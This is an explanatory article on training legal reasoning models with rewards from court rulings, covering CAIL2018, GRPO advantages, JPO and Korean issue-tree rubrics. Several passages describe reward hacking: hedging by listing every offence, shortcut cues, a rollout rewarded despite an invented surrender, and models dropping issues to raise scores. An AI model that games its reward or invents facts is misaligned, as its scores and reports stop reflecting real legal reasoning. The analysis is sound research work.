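# Court rulings as rewards for training legal reasoning models

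## How a court ruling becomes a training reward

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from the facts of a case. Researchers have attempted it since the 1950s, first with statistics over small collections of rulings, then with programs that sort texts into categories, and now with large language models. Since 2025, some researchers have also used rulings to reward language models during training. They have a model reason through a case in writing, compare its conclusion with the court's, and convert the match into a numerical reward that guides further training. They hope the model will learn to reason about law by learning to reach the same conclusions as the court.

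### One theft, three answers

In an invented case from China, where most of this work happens, a man opens an unlocked van at night, takes a laptop worth 4,000 yuan and sells it two days later. The police find him through the buyer, and he confesses. A model reads these facts and has to produce the applicable article of the criminal law, the charge, and the prison term in months.

A Chinese lawyer could quickly work out most of the likely ruling. Article 264, in the English text of China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), punishes theft of a "relatively large" amount with up to three years in prison, theft of a large amount with three to ten years, and theft of an especially large amount with ten years to life. A 2013 interpretation by the country's highest court and its top prosecution office sets the thresholds for these bands at 1,000, 30,000 and 300,000 yuan,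 according to Xinhua's *China raises threshold for recognizing theft* (2013). The interpretation is still in use, and the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026) listed it beside Article 264 among the relevant provisions in its guiding cases of January 2026. The laptop therefore falls in the lowest band, and the confession counts in the man's favour. Suppose the court gave him seven months. The record would then contain "Article 264, theft, seven months", and these three entries together are the label, the stored answer for this case.

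A small difference in the facts can change the label substantially. If the man had hit the van's owner to get away, Article 269 would have brought the case under the robbery article, which has a minimum sentence of three years. Theft and robbery are the standard example of charges that programs confuse, and *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) uses it in describing a large Chinese competition in judgment prediction. Predicting the prison term was the hardest task. The best entries scored 78 out of 100 on it, compared with 91 and 88 on the other two tasks, because a judge weighs many circumstances that a short statement of facts may barely mention. The organisers therefore gave partial credit for near misses. A guess of ten months instead of the court's seven would have earned 0.8 of a point.

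The courts have already published these labels, so nobody has to write them by hand. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known collection, the one behind the competition, in *CAIL2018*. They began with 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online, the public database of the Supreme People's Court. They kept only judgments with a single defendant, dropped rare charges and articles, and used fixed text patterns to extract the article, charge and prison term from the part of the document that states the result. That left 2,676,075 cases covering 183 articles and 202 charges. The input is the section on facts in the same document, so a model trained on this data works from the judgment's written account of the evidence rather than the evidence itself.

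The collection is also dominated by a few charges, so a model can be accurate overall while doing poorly on most charges. The ten most common charges make up 79% of the cases, and the ten rarest make up 0.12%. A simple neural network that Xiao and colleagues trained as a baseline predicted the right charge in 97.6% of cases. But the share of cases it got right for each charge, averaged over all charges, was 21.4%.

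Later collections are larger or contain newer cases. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) lists one with about 1.13 million criminal and 1.10 million civil cases. For *JPO* (2026), Kang, Liu and colleagues gathered criminal judgments from 2024 to 2026 because older ones may no longer reflect current cases and wording. But *LegalEvolver*, a system from November 2026, still takes part of its training data from CAIL2018.

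### Why developers turned to rulings in 2025

The labels had been available for years, but in January 2025 new evidence appeared of what training on checkable answers can do. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and strengthens whatever scored well. For the first version, R1-Zero, the developers supplied no worked solutions. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. A second reward, with the same weight as the one for correctness, covered the format of the answer. The content of the reasoning was not scored. Over the training run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of reasoning grew longer and began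 to include checks and second attempts.

This kind of score is called a verifiable reward, and a program computes it by checking an answer against a stored correct answer or a fixed test. The usual alternative is a reward model, a separate neural network trained to grade answers. Another reason DeepSeek's developers preferred verifiable rewards is that they had seen models learn to exploit reward models during large-scale training.

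Law looked like a natural next field. A compiler can't check a legal argument, and most research groups can't afford to have lawyers grade hundreds of thousands of them, but published rulings are free and a few lines of code can compare them with a model's answers. By August 2025, *LEGAL∆* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had applied the DeepSeek recipe to Chinese law, with CAIL2018 as one of its two sources of training data. Like most legal models, and unlike R1-Zero, its model first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples were 450 chains of legal reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written. Reinforcement learning followed.

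The analogy with mathematics has a weak point. Any competent checker will find the same answer to an equation, but Article 264 permits five or twelve months in the laptop case as well as the seven the court imposed. A different judge might have chosen either, and the program that computes the reward would then have marked the same reasoning differently.

### GRPO step by step

Most of these projects train with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods need a second large network to estimate how well the model is likely to do on a question. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

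For the laptop case, training would go as follows. The model reads the facts and writes a group of G complete answers, each with its own reasoning. Such an answer is a rollout, and because the model samples its words with some randomness, the rollouts differ. DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1, Dai and colleagues six, Kang and colleagues five. A program then reads the conclusion of each rollout, compares it with the court's label and assigns a reward *r*. Next it converts every reward into an advantage, which expresses how far the rollout lies above or below its group:

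A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here *std* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the words of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the change small, it limits how much credit a single update can get for shifting the probability of any word, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with other cases and new rollouts from the updated model.

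Suppose the group has eight rollouts and, to keep things simple, the reward is 1 for the right charge and 0 for a wrong one. Three rollouts conclude that the man committed theft. The other five settle on robbery, or on keeping property that someone had entrusted to him. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of correct rollouts, which gives √15/8, about 0.484. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The three pushes up and the five pushes down cancel exactly. (Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, in which case the figures are +1.21 and −0.72. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

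Now suppose all eight name theft. Every reward is 1, which equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight are wrong. In both cases the standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a group equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the incorrect ones. For a given difference, an even split between correct and incorrect rollouts produces the largest update.

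Silent groups are common. If a model gets a question right with probability p, the chance that all G answers are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, this is about 2% at the success rate in the laptop example, and about 66% for a question the model gets right 95% or 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick report a 44% share of silent groups for groups of eight on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. Comparable counts for legal data would be useful, because the uneven mix of charges in CAIL2018 suggests that a fine-tuned model nearly always gets many cases with common charges right and nearly always misses many with rare ones.

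In practice the prison term breaks many of these ties. Suppose all eight rollouts name theft and Article 264, seven propose nine months, one proposes eight, and the court imposed seven. If the reward gives graded credit for closeness, the eight-month rollout scores slightly higher than the rest. Its advantage is √7, about +2.65, and the others get −0.38. A group in which one rollout names the right charge and seven name the wrong one gets the same figures. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so a difference of one month, within a range where judges differ, can affect the training update as much as the difference between theft and robbery. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the size of the gap still matters.

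### What the match with the ruling leaves out

*DeepSeekMath* describes two ways to assign the reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and every word of the rollout receives the same advantage. For a legal model, the reward depends on how well the answer matches the court's ruling. A process reward scores the reasoning that leads to the answer. It can score each step or, in law, the issues the answer covers or the factors it identifies. Developers often add auxiliary rewards for format, citations or style.

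In a case that Kang and colleagues print in an appendix, a man pushed his neighbour in a quarrel over drainage pipes, and the neighbour broke a leg. The court convicted the man of intentional injury under Article 234 and sentenced him to twelve months. The model gave the same article and charge, which earned full marks, and a sentence of ten months, which earned about 0.61. But its reasoning started from roughly a year and reduced it to ten months on the grounds that the defendant had surrendered voluntarily, though the facts as printed mention no surrender. An outcome reward doesn't score the reasoning, so it reinforces the invented surrender along with the rest of the rollout if the rollout did better than its group.

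Critics of outcome rewards worry that models will learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the ruling in the data but aren't legal reasons for it. For example, if most cases in which goods go missing at night end in a theft conviction, a model could learn to predict theft from the word "night", even though the time of day is irrelevant to whether the taking was theft or robbery. Kang and colleagues warn that models trained only on facts and final labels can pick up shallow correlations like this.

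In reward hacking, a related failure, the model raises its reward without getting better at the task the reward was meant to measure. If the scoring program only searched the answer for the court's charge, a rollout that listed every property offence in the criminal code would score perfectly. Unlike a shortcut, which exploits a regularity in the cases, reward hacking exploits the scoring itself, but the two can be hard to tell apart in a trained model.

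Labels can also be noisy, because a ruling may be wrong, the extraction step may record it incorrectly, or courts may treat similar cases differently. This label noise is random if the errors have no consistent direction and systematic if they do, as when courts in one region sentence thieves more harshly than courts elsewhere. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) distinguishes wrong stored answers from faulty checking programs and observes that noise in real data tends to be systematic. In mathematics, someone can usually find the correct answer and fix the label, but a prison term may have no agreed correct answer.

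Three questions recur in research on these rewards. Does the model learn to reason about law, or only to reach the usual result? How do bad rulings affect a model rewarded for agreeing with them? Would a model that matched the courts almost perfectly be judging well?

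## What developers reward and the gains they report

Developers who applied DeepSeek's training recipe to law mostly start from a fairly small open model, but they reward different things. Some reward only the right answer. Others give partial credit for an incomplete list of legal articles or a sentence close to the one the court imposed. Most also add a small reward for the form or content of the reasoning.

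### Right or wrong

The simplest reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reward to train a model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The labels came from the answer keys of Chinese legal examinations, not court rulings, so the study shows how the method works when each question has an agreed answer. A correct answer earned 0.9, the required format earned 0.1, and a second language model's rating of the reasoning could add as much as 0.2.

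Averaged over three Chinese legal benchmarks, the model scored 46.6% before training, 48.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 50.4% after reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues report 53.2% for the finished system, which combines training with extra processing when it answers a question. The system samples several answers, one language model criticises them, another revises the weak ones, and a vote decides the final answer.

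Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, applied the all-or-nothing rule to calculating sums of money. They drew their questions from Chinese civil judgments on work injuries, traffic accidents and payments to former employees, and the model had to state the exact sum. Older legal models often fail at the arithmetic. One calculated three months' pay at 7,076 yuan a month as 24,792 yuan instead of 21,228.

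LexPam skips supervised fine-tuning because worked legal reasoning is expensive to write and prone to error. A model with 7 billion parameters first attempts the training questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then trains by reinforcement learning, first on the questions the larger model solved and then on those it missed. The small model got 60.65% of the sums exactly right, compared with 31.52% for a general reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and 73.42% for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. This suggests that a small model can compete on a narrow legal task, but the comparisons are between different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward.

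Models trained with reinforcement learning can also do worse than models trained in other ways. In *ReGal*, Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on judgments of the Supreme Court of India to predict whether the court accepted or rejected an appeal and explain the result. After supervised fine-tuning on 12,178 cases and a round of reinforcement learning, it did worse than both the commercial model GPT-3.5 and models given only supervised fine-tuning.

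Nigam and colleagues blame a poorly aligned reward, the difficulty of legal language and the lack of earlier training on legal text. Unusually, their reward came from a separate neural network trained to recognise correct predictions, even though the data contained the court's verdict on every appeal, so the network's mistakes went into the training. The inputs were also long. The Indian judgments in their data average about 4,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the statements of facts that Kang and colleagues collected from Chinese judgments average 217. The study can't separate these causes, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains reported elsewhere are automatic.

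### Partial credit for articles and prison terms

A court may apply several articles, and a model may find some and miss others. Kang and colleagues call their method Juris Policy Optimization, or JPO, and it scores articles by multiplying two fractions:

R_article = (|Â ∩ A| / |Â|) × (|Â ∩ A| / |A|)

A is the set of articles the court applied, Â is the set the model named, and Â ∩ A contains the articles in both. The first fraction is precision, the share of the model's articles that the court also applied. The second is recall, the share of the court's articles that the model named. If the model names Article 264 and Article 25, which covers joint crimes, in the laptop case, but the court applied only Article 264, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so the reward is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A model that names no article gets 0. The formula for charges is the same.

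Multiplying the fractions penalizes hedging. A model that named ten articles to be sure of including the right one would earn 1/10 × 1 = 0.1, so listing every property offence no longer works. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 penalizes hedging less, giving 0.67 for the two articles and 0.18 for the ten. Neither formula gives much partial credit in ordinary cases. The judgments in Kang and colleagues' collection average 1.04 articles and 1.02 charges, so a model that makes a single guess nearly always gets 1 or 0.

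For prison terms the partial credit matters far more. JPO uses

R_sentence = exp(−ξ × |Ŝ − S| / S)

where S is the court's sentence, Ŝ is the model's, and ξ, which Kang and colleagues set to 3, controls how fast the reward falls. If the court imposed seven months, a guess of seven earns 1, eight earns 0.65, ten earns 0.28 and fourteen earns 0.05. The formula divides by the court's sentence, so longer terms leave more room for error. Missing a three-year sentence by three months still earns 0.78.

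Su and colleagues divide the error by the longer of the predicted and actual terms and subtract the result from 1. The ten-month guess earns 0.70, close to the 0.8 it would have earned in the 2018 competition. Guesses that are too short score lower than guesses that are too long by the same amount, so a guess of four months, which is as far from the actual seven as ten is, earns 0.57. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) sorts prison terms into classes and bases the reward on the class rather than the exact number of months.

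GRPO only compares rollouts with one another, so two reward formulas that rank a group's prison terms in the same order push the model in broadly the same direction. The steepness of the reward curve matters more when one rollout has the better charge and another the better prison term, because a steeper curve gives more weight to the length of the term.

### Rewards for the reasoning

Developers who also want to reward the reasoning need some way to score it, and they have tried several cheap ones.

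In the second stage of LexPam, a program searches the answer for terms that a proper calculation should mention. For traffic accidents these are liability, insurance and the compensation calculation, and an answer that mentions two of the three gets two thirds of the bonus. The program checks only whether the model mentions liability, not whether it handles liability correctly.

Su and colleagues train a system, Judge-R1, to write entire judgment documents. Matching the court's legal articles, charges, sentences and fines earns 60% of the reward. Another 30% depends on how close the text is in meaning to the court's own, as measured by a neural network. The last 10% is for reasoning of suitable length with little repetition.

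On 501 test cases, a version with four billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.940 for charges and 0.738 for cited articles, compared with 0.908 and 0.640 after supervised fine-tuning alone. But Su and colleagues had also built a new search tool for the model, and much of the improvement in citations may come from it. The tool put 78% of the relevant legal material among its first five results, up from 55% for the previous best tool. With only supervised fine-tuning and an ordinary search tool, the model scored 0.934 on charges, so the full system added 0.006.

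Cai and colleagues instead used a language model to grade the reasoning. The grader compared it with the standard answer and gave 2, 1 or 0 points for full, partial or no agreement, and each point added 0.1 to the reward. In a test on examination questions, the trained model learned faster and reached higher accuracy with this reward than without it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the reasoning itself, so the test shows that the grader helped the model find right answers, but not whether its arguments improved.

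Dai and colleagues use the model's own confidence. Their reward multiplies the score for correctness by a factor between 0 and 1:

R_info = R_legal × σ(ΔQ × T)

A program computes ΔQ by measuring how strongly the model favours its answer after writing out the reasoning, then subtracting the same measure taken without the reasoning. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and T, set to 0.2, controls its sensitivity. The factor is 0.5 if the reasoning leaves the model's confidence unchanged, 0.73 if it raises the measure by five units, and 0.27 if it lowers it by five. An answer that earns no credit for correctness gets no reward, however confident the model is. The formula rewards reasoning that makes the model more confident in a right answer, and legally poor reasoning could do that too.

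Dai and colleagues also trained a version with the plain correctness reward, so the effect of the confidence factor can be measured separately. They tested a model with 14 billion parameters on five tasks: identifying articles of law, charges and prison terms, comparing similar cases, and calculating sums of money. Its average score was 63.5% before training and 67.6% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with the plain reward raised it to 70.5%, and adding the confidence factor raised it to 73.5%.

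About three quarters of the total gain from reinforcement learning came from one task, prison terms. Accuracy on that task rose from 45.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 56.2% with the plain reward and 67.1% with the full one. The score for charges rose by less than three points and the score for articles by less than one. On a separate benchmark that Dai and colleagues used to test whether the skills carried over, the average rose only from 80.9% to 82.9%.

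### Juris Policy Optimization in full

JPO (Kang et al., August 2026) combines most of these ideas and divides a criminal judgment into four steps. The model extracts the relevant facts, matches them to articles of law, determines the charge from those articles, and works out the sentence, starting from the range the law allows and adjusting for circumstances such as a confession.

Judgment collections seldom contain reasoning in this form, so a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, is given the facts and the court's decision and writes the reasoning that connects them. In early experiments it reasoned backwards from the decision, so Kang and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make it reason forward from the facts. This raised the final model's score for prison terms from 0.522 to 0.551. The smaller model learns the four steps through supervised fine-tuning on 239,515 such cases and then undergoes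 reinforcement learning on another 9,691.

The reward for reinforcement learning has three parts:

R = 0.75 × R_legal + 0.0625 × R_structure + 0.1875 × R_consistency

The legal part of the reward combines the formulas for articles, charges and sentences with a check of the output format. The structure part gives credit for each of the four steps that appears in the answer, and more credit for a longer step, up to a limit, to discourage empty headings. The consistency part uses statistics from past cases to estimate whether the articles fit the facts, the charge fits the articles and the sentence fits the charge. When Kang and colleagues gave the three parts equal weight, which rewarded good form at the expense of the right result, a three-billion-parameter model's F1 for charges fell from 0.921 to 0.893.

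JPO also adjusts the reward for individual words, favoring words the model was uncertain about and words in steps with high consistency scores. It reinforces these words more if the rollout did better than its group and penalizes them less if it did worse, which protects good steps in bad answers.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on 20,396 cases from their own collection and on two older benchmarks, CAIL2018 and LawBench. For a model with seven billion parameters, the results on their own collection were:

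| Measure | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | JPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles (F1) | 0.618 | 0.893 | 0.937 |
| Charges (F1) | 0.573 | 0.871 | 0.928 |
| Prison term (reward formula) | 0.211 | 0.422 | 0.551 |

If a model missed every prison term by the same proportion, a score of 0.422 would mean an error of about 29%, and 0.551 an error of about 20%. On a seven-month sentence, the median in this collection, the error would fall from two months to 1.4 months. The test uses the same formula as the reward, so the comparison would be unfair if the model had only adapted to the shape of the curve. Kang and colleagues therefore rescored the same answers with ξ set to values from 1 to 5, and JPO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning each time.

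They also measured the gain in stages for the three-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward alone raised the F1 for charges from 0.847 to 0.869 and the prison-term score from 0.391 to 0.454. The complete method reached 0.921 and 0.536. So the outcome reward accounted for 30% of the improvement on charges and 43% on prison terms, and the rest came from the other rewards and the uneven weighting of words.

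After training, the same small model slightly outscored DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model with no special training for the task, with an F1 for charges of 0.921 against 0.908. Kang and colleagues also estimate that processing a thousand cases costs $0.16 with their model and about $9.70 with GPT-5.2.

JPO's reported lead of about seven points over the best earlier system on CAIL2018 is uncertain, as is its performance on rare charges. In their main results, Kang and colleagues say they average F1 over cases, so common charges such as theft dominate the figure. For the comparison with older systems, they say they averaged over labels, which gives the rarest charge as much weight as the most common. These two averages can differ greatly, as Xiao and colleagues' baseline showed. Yet JPO's scores for articles and charges are identical to three decimals under both descriptions, for both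 model sizes, so one of the descriptions is probably mistaken.

Most of the remaining errors involve fine legal distinctions. In 27.5% of them the model missed a secondary article, in 25.3% it had the right charge but the wrong sentencing range, and in 21.6% it confused similar charges. The F1 for charges also fell on harder cases, from 0.928 to 0.836 on cases with several charges and to 0.724 on cases with several defendants, which the training data excluded. JPO still outperformed supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of case.

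Agreement with the court is weak evidence of the quality of the four reasoning steps, so Kang and colleagues had three legal experts mark each step as satisfactory or not. The experts read the answers of the untrained, fine-tuned and JPO models to 800 cases, without knowing which model had written each one. They approved the JPO model's reasoning about the sentence in 70% of cases, compared with 47% for the fine-tuned model and 28% for the untrained one. For the charge, the figures were 77%, 59% and 49%. The experts agreed well with one another. Their ratings are better evidence of the quality of the written reasoning than any automatic score in these studies.

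Kang and colleagues then compared the experts' marks with the automatic consistency scores. The correlations were between 0.64 and 0.72, where 1 means that both put the answers in the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was weakest for the step from charge to sentence, where individual circumstances matter most. These results support the consistency part of the reward, which carries less than a fifth of the weight. Most of the weight goes to matching the court's articles, charge and prison term, and the comparison didn't test whether a close match indicates good reasoning.

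### How much reinforcement learning adds

In the JPO table, supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement on articles and charges before training with rewards began. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) shows the same pattern more clearly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and tested it on ChJGBench, a set of 3,462 real Chinese criminal, civil and administrative cases.

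Hu and colleagues began with 2.73 million training examples. The questions and answers came from court documents, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. To filter out bad reasoning, they gave each piece to the model they were about to train and kept it only if the model could reach the court's answer from it within a few attempts. The reasoning is about four times as long as the answer, so ordinary fine-tuning mostly trains the model to imitate the reasoning. They therefore averaged the errors in the two parts separately and gave each part equal weight.

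For the second stage they designed a method called LABPO. Its main reward, which measures the same things as the final test, stays on throughout. Six auxiliary rewards are used one at a time alongside it. They cover the output format (two rewards), the format of citations, the writing style, whether the cited statutes exist, and whether those statutes support the conclusion. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, grades the style and the support for the conclusion. Every 100 steps a program tests the model on a separate set of cases. If the current auxiliary reward has stopped helping, the program switches it off, returns the model to its best earlier state and turns on the next reward.

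Supervised fine-tuning raised the average score on ChJGBench from 0.641 to 0.767. Reinforcement learning with LABPO then raised it to 0.779, so fine-tuning produced 91% of the total gain. The largest improvement was in naming the applicable statutes, where the score rose from 0.315 to 0.667 with fine-tuning and then to 0.689 with reinforcement learning. This pattern would make sense if the model mainly lacked knowledge of Chinese statutes, because examples can supply article numbers directly, while a reward can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes produces.

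The base model already scored 0.960 on charges, which left almost no room for improvement. Fine-tuning raised the score to 0.975, and reinforcement learning left it at 0.974. The score for prison terms rose from 0.727 to 0.770 with fine-tuning, then slipped to 0.766 after reinforcement learning. A study that reported only the final 97.4% accuracy on charges would mostly be reporting the base model's ability before legal training.

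Hu and colleagues also tried ordinary GRPO with the main reward alone, which raised the average from 0.7667 to 0.7684, a gain of 0.0017. Adding all six auxiliary rewards at once did no better, at 0.7671. Random variation could easily explain gains this small. In another experiment, which started from the untrained model, five runs that differed only in the order of the six auxiliary rewards had final scores up to 0.0064 apart. The complete method's gain of 0.012 is larger than that, though still modest.

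Other results in the same study are more favourable to reinforcement learning. Charge prediction was much harder for Qwen3-8B on LawBench, where it scored 0.537 before training. Fine-tuning raised the score to 0.613 and reinforcement learning to 0.666. Results also depend on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model of the same size from Meta, scored only 0.221 on ChJGBench's charges before training, then 0.862 after fine-tuning and 0.893 after reinforcement learning.

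Across the studies, reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share of the gain when less supervised fine-tuning comes before it. All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Examples for fine-tuning | Measure | Untrained | Fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning | Share of gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 450 | Average of five tasks | 63.5 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 59% |
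| Cai and colleagues | 16,535 | Average of three benchmarks | 46.6 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 63% |
| Kang and colleagues | 239,515 | Charges | 57.3 | 87.1 | 92.8 | 16% |
| Kang and colleagues | 239,515 | Prison term | 21.1 | 42.2 | 55.1 | 38% |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,734,100 | ChJGBench average | 64.1 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 9% |

The table alone can't establish the pattern because the models, tests and rewards all differ. But Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern within one study. LABPO added 0.033 to the untrained model, 0.029 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.012 after their improved fine-tuning, because a model that has already learned more from examples has less left to learn from rewards.

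The reported gains from fine-tuning also depend on rulings. Kang and colleagues' teacher model explains a decision it has already seen, and Hu and colleagues discard reasoning that doesn't lead their model to the court's answer. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore both train the model to agree with courts. The small share of the gain credited to reinforcement learning measures what a reward adds to imitation, not the total influence of the rulings.

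### What better agreement can and can't show

Nearly all of these tests measure agreement with answers that the developers kept out of training. The models trained on rulings couldn't have memorised the test cases, so their improvement is evidence that they learned something general. To guard against memorisation, Kang and colleagues searched their training data for near-copies of the CAIL2018 and LawBench cases and removed the 41 they found.

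The test cases closely resemble the training cases. Kang and colleagues' collection comes from the same public database as CAIL2018, and Zhang and colleagues point out that LawBench's prison-term task derives from CAIL2018. A model can do well on all three by learning how Chinese criminal courts usually decide and how they write up the facts. The weaker results on cases with several defendants suggest that performance drops quickly on less familiar kinds of cases.

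The scores also can't show why a model agrees with the court. In the laptop case, one model might work from the value of the goods and the confession, as a lawyer would. Another might have learned that short accounts of a single theft with a quick arrest tend to go with sentences of about seven months. Both would answer seven months, earn the full reward and raise the benchmark score equally. Only the first would change its answer if the laptop's value alone changed to 40,000 yuan.

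The ratings from Kang and colleagues' experts only partly close this gap, because the experts judged the text of the explanations, and a model can write a sound explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. The model they rated learned to write such explanations from a teacher that already knew the result.

An outcome reward gives the two models the same score, so *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* adds a second reward for identifying the factors that affect the sentence, such as the amount stolen, the number of offences and whether the defendant confessed.

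## Experiments that change only the reward

It is hard to tell from a finished system whether such an extra reward helps, because its developers have usually changed the training data and the search tools as well. A cleaner test is to train one model several times on the same cases and change only the reward. A few groups have done this for legal models since 2025.

### A judgment as a tree of issues

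The most detailed comparison uses Korean judgments. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) collected 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from district courts in a dataset called LEGIT. They kept only cases whose outcome follows from the law once the court has settled the disputed points, so LEGIT has no choices like the one between seven months and twelve in the laptop case. The model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claim and predicts the court's order. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the descriptions of the facts from the whole judgment, including the court's reasoning, so they may contain hints about the result.

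Gemini also turned each judgment into a tree, in which every node holds an argument by one of the parties and the court's conclusion on it. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer after a death. The root of the tree holds their claim for payment and the court's order dismissing it. The next level down holds the question of whether the policy covered the death, and the level below that holds the conditions for cover, which required the accident to be sudden, fortuitous and external. Choking would have counted as external, but the deceased had fainted after drinking on several earlier occasions, which pointed to an existing medical condition.

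Models failed on this case in different ways. EXAONE 3.5, a small Korean model, never listed the three conditions and produced an irrelevant analysis. OpenAI's o3 considered the cause of death but relied on a paramedic's report and wrongly concluded that the man had choked.

An answer can earn up to ten points. If the tree has N issues below the root, the score is

score = 5 × (1 if the order is correct, otherwise 0) + (2/N) × (issues covered) + (3/N) × (issues covered and decided correctly)

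If N is five, each issue is worth 0.4 points for coverage and another 0.6 for the right conclusion. An answer that rightly dismisses the insurance claim, covers three issues and decides two of them correctly gets 5 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 7.4. An answer that wrongly orders payment but covers all five issues and decides four correctly gets 2 + 2.4 = 4.4, less than the 5 points for a correct order with no reasoning.

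Language models grade the answers one issue at a time. To check them, Lee and colleagues had two groups of licensed Korean lawyers mark the same 44 answers, which involved 300 issues. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.67. The two groups of lawyers agreed at 0.87, and the commercial models from OpenAI and Google agreed with the lawyers at between 0.62 and 0.74. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also more generous than the lawyers, and sometimes counted an issue as covered when the answer only discussed a similar legal concept. Small open models graded poorly. Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, agreed with the lawyers at only 0.20.

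### Two rewards for one small model

Lee and colleagues also used Gemma-3-4B for their training experiment, with GRPO and eight rollouts per case. One run rewarded a correct order with ten points and anything else with zero, while the other used the tree score as the reward. In both runs, a rollout lost five points if it slipped into another language or kept repeating itself. A larger Gemma model graded the rollouts during training, and Gemini graded the final test so that the trained model couldn't benefit from quirks of its training grader.

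On the 300 test cases, the untrained model averaged 4.02 points. Training on the final order alone raised this to 4.31, and training on the whole tree raised it to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of an untrained Gemma model almost seven times the size. The test favours the tree-trained model because it uses the same score as that model's reward. More surprisingly, Lee and colleagues report that the tree-trained model also predicted the final order correctly more often than the model trained on the order alone, but they don't give the size of the difference.

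Silent groups are a likely explanation. If all eight rollouts order the insurer to pay, the order-only reward gives each of them zero and the model learns nothing from the case. The tree reward still separates a rollout that addresses whether the cause of death was external from one that doesn't. The tree may therefore be the only source of useful feedback on hard cases, where a small model rarely gets the order right. Lee and colleagues didn't count silent groups, so this is a conjecture.

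Lee and colleagues ran each training condition only once, because of the cost. Half of the score depends on getting the order right, with no partial credit, so if a model gets about 40% of the orders right, the choice of 300 test cases alone gives its average score a standard error of at least 0.14 points. Using the same cases for every version removes some of this noise, but the gain of 0.29 from the order-only reward could easily shrink in a second run. The gain of 0.75 from the tree is harder to attribute to chance. Both runs also used early stopping, so they may have trained for different numbers of steps.

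### Why dropping an issue can pay

Training on the tree led the model to decide more issues correctly but cover fewer of them, even though covering more issues increases the reward.

Taken alone, raising a doubtful issue can only add points. It earns 2/N for coverage and another 3/N if the conclusion is right. But a wrong conclusion on that issue can lead to errors on the larger issues above it in the tree and in the order, which is worth five points. Lee and colleagues found that the models they tested got a larger issue wrong more often when they had decided a smaller issue beneath it incorrectly than when they had raised none of the smaller issues.

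Let q be the chance that the model decides the doubtful issue correctly, and d the amount by which raising the issue lowers its chance of getting the order right. Raising the issue brings (2 + 3q)/N points on average and costs 5d. Dropping it pays when

d > (2 + 3q) / (5N)

With five issues and an even chance of deciding this one correctly, the threshold is 3.5/25 = 0.14. The model earns more by omitting the issue if raising it would lower the chance of getting the order right by more than 14 percentage points. With ten issues the threshold falls to 7 percentage points, because each issue is worth half as much while the order is still worth five. The incentive to omit issues is therefore strongest in cases with the most issues.

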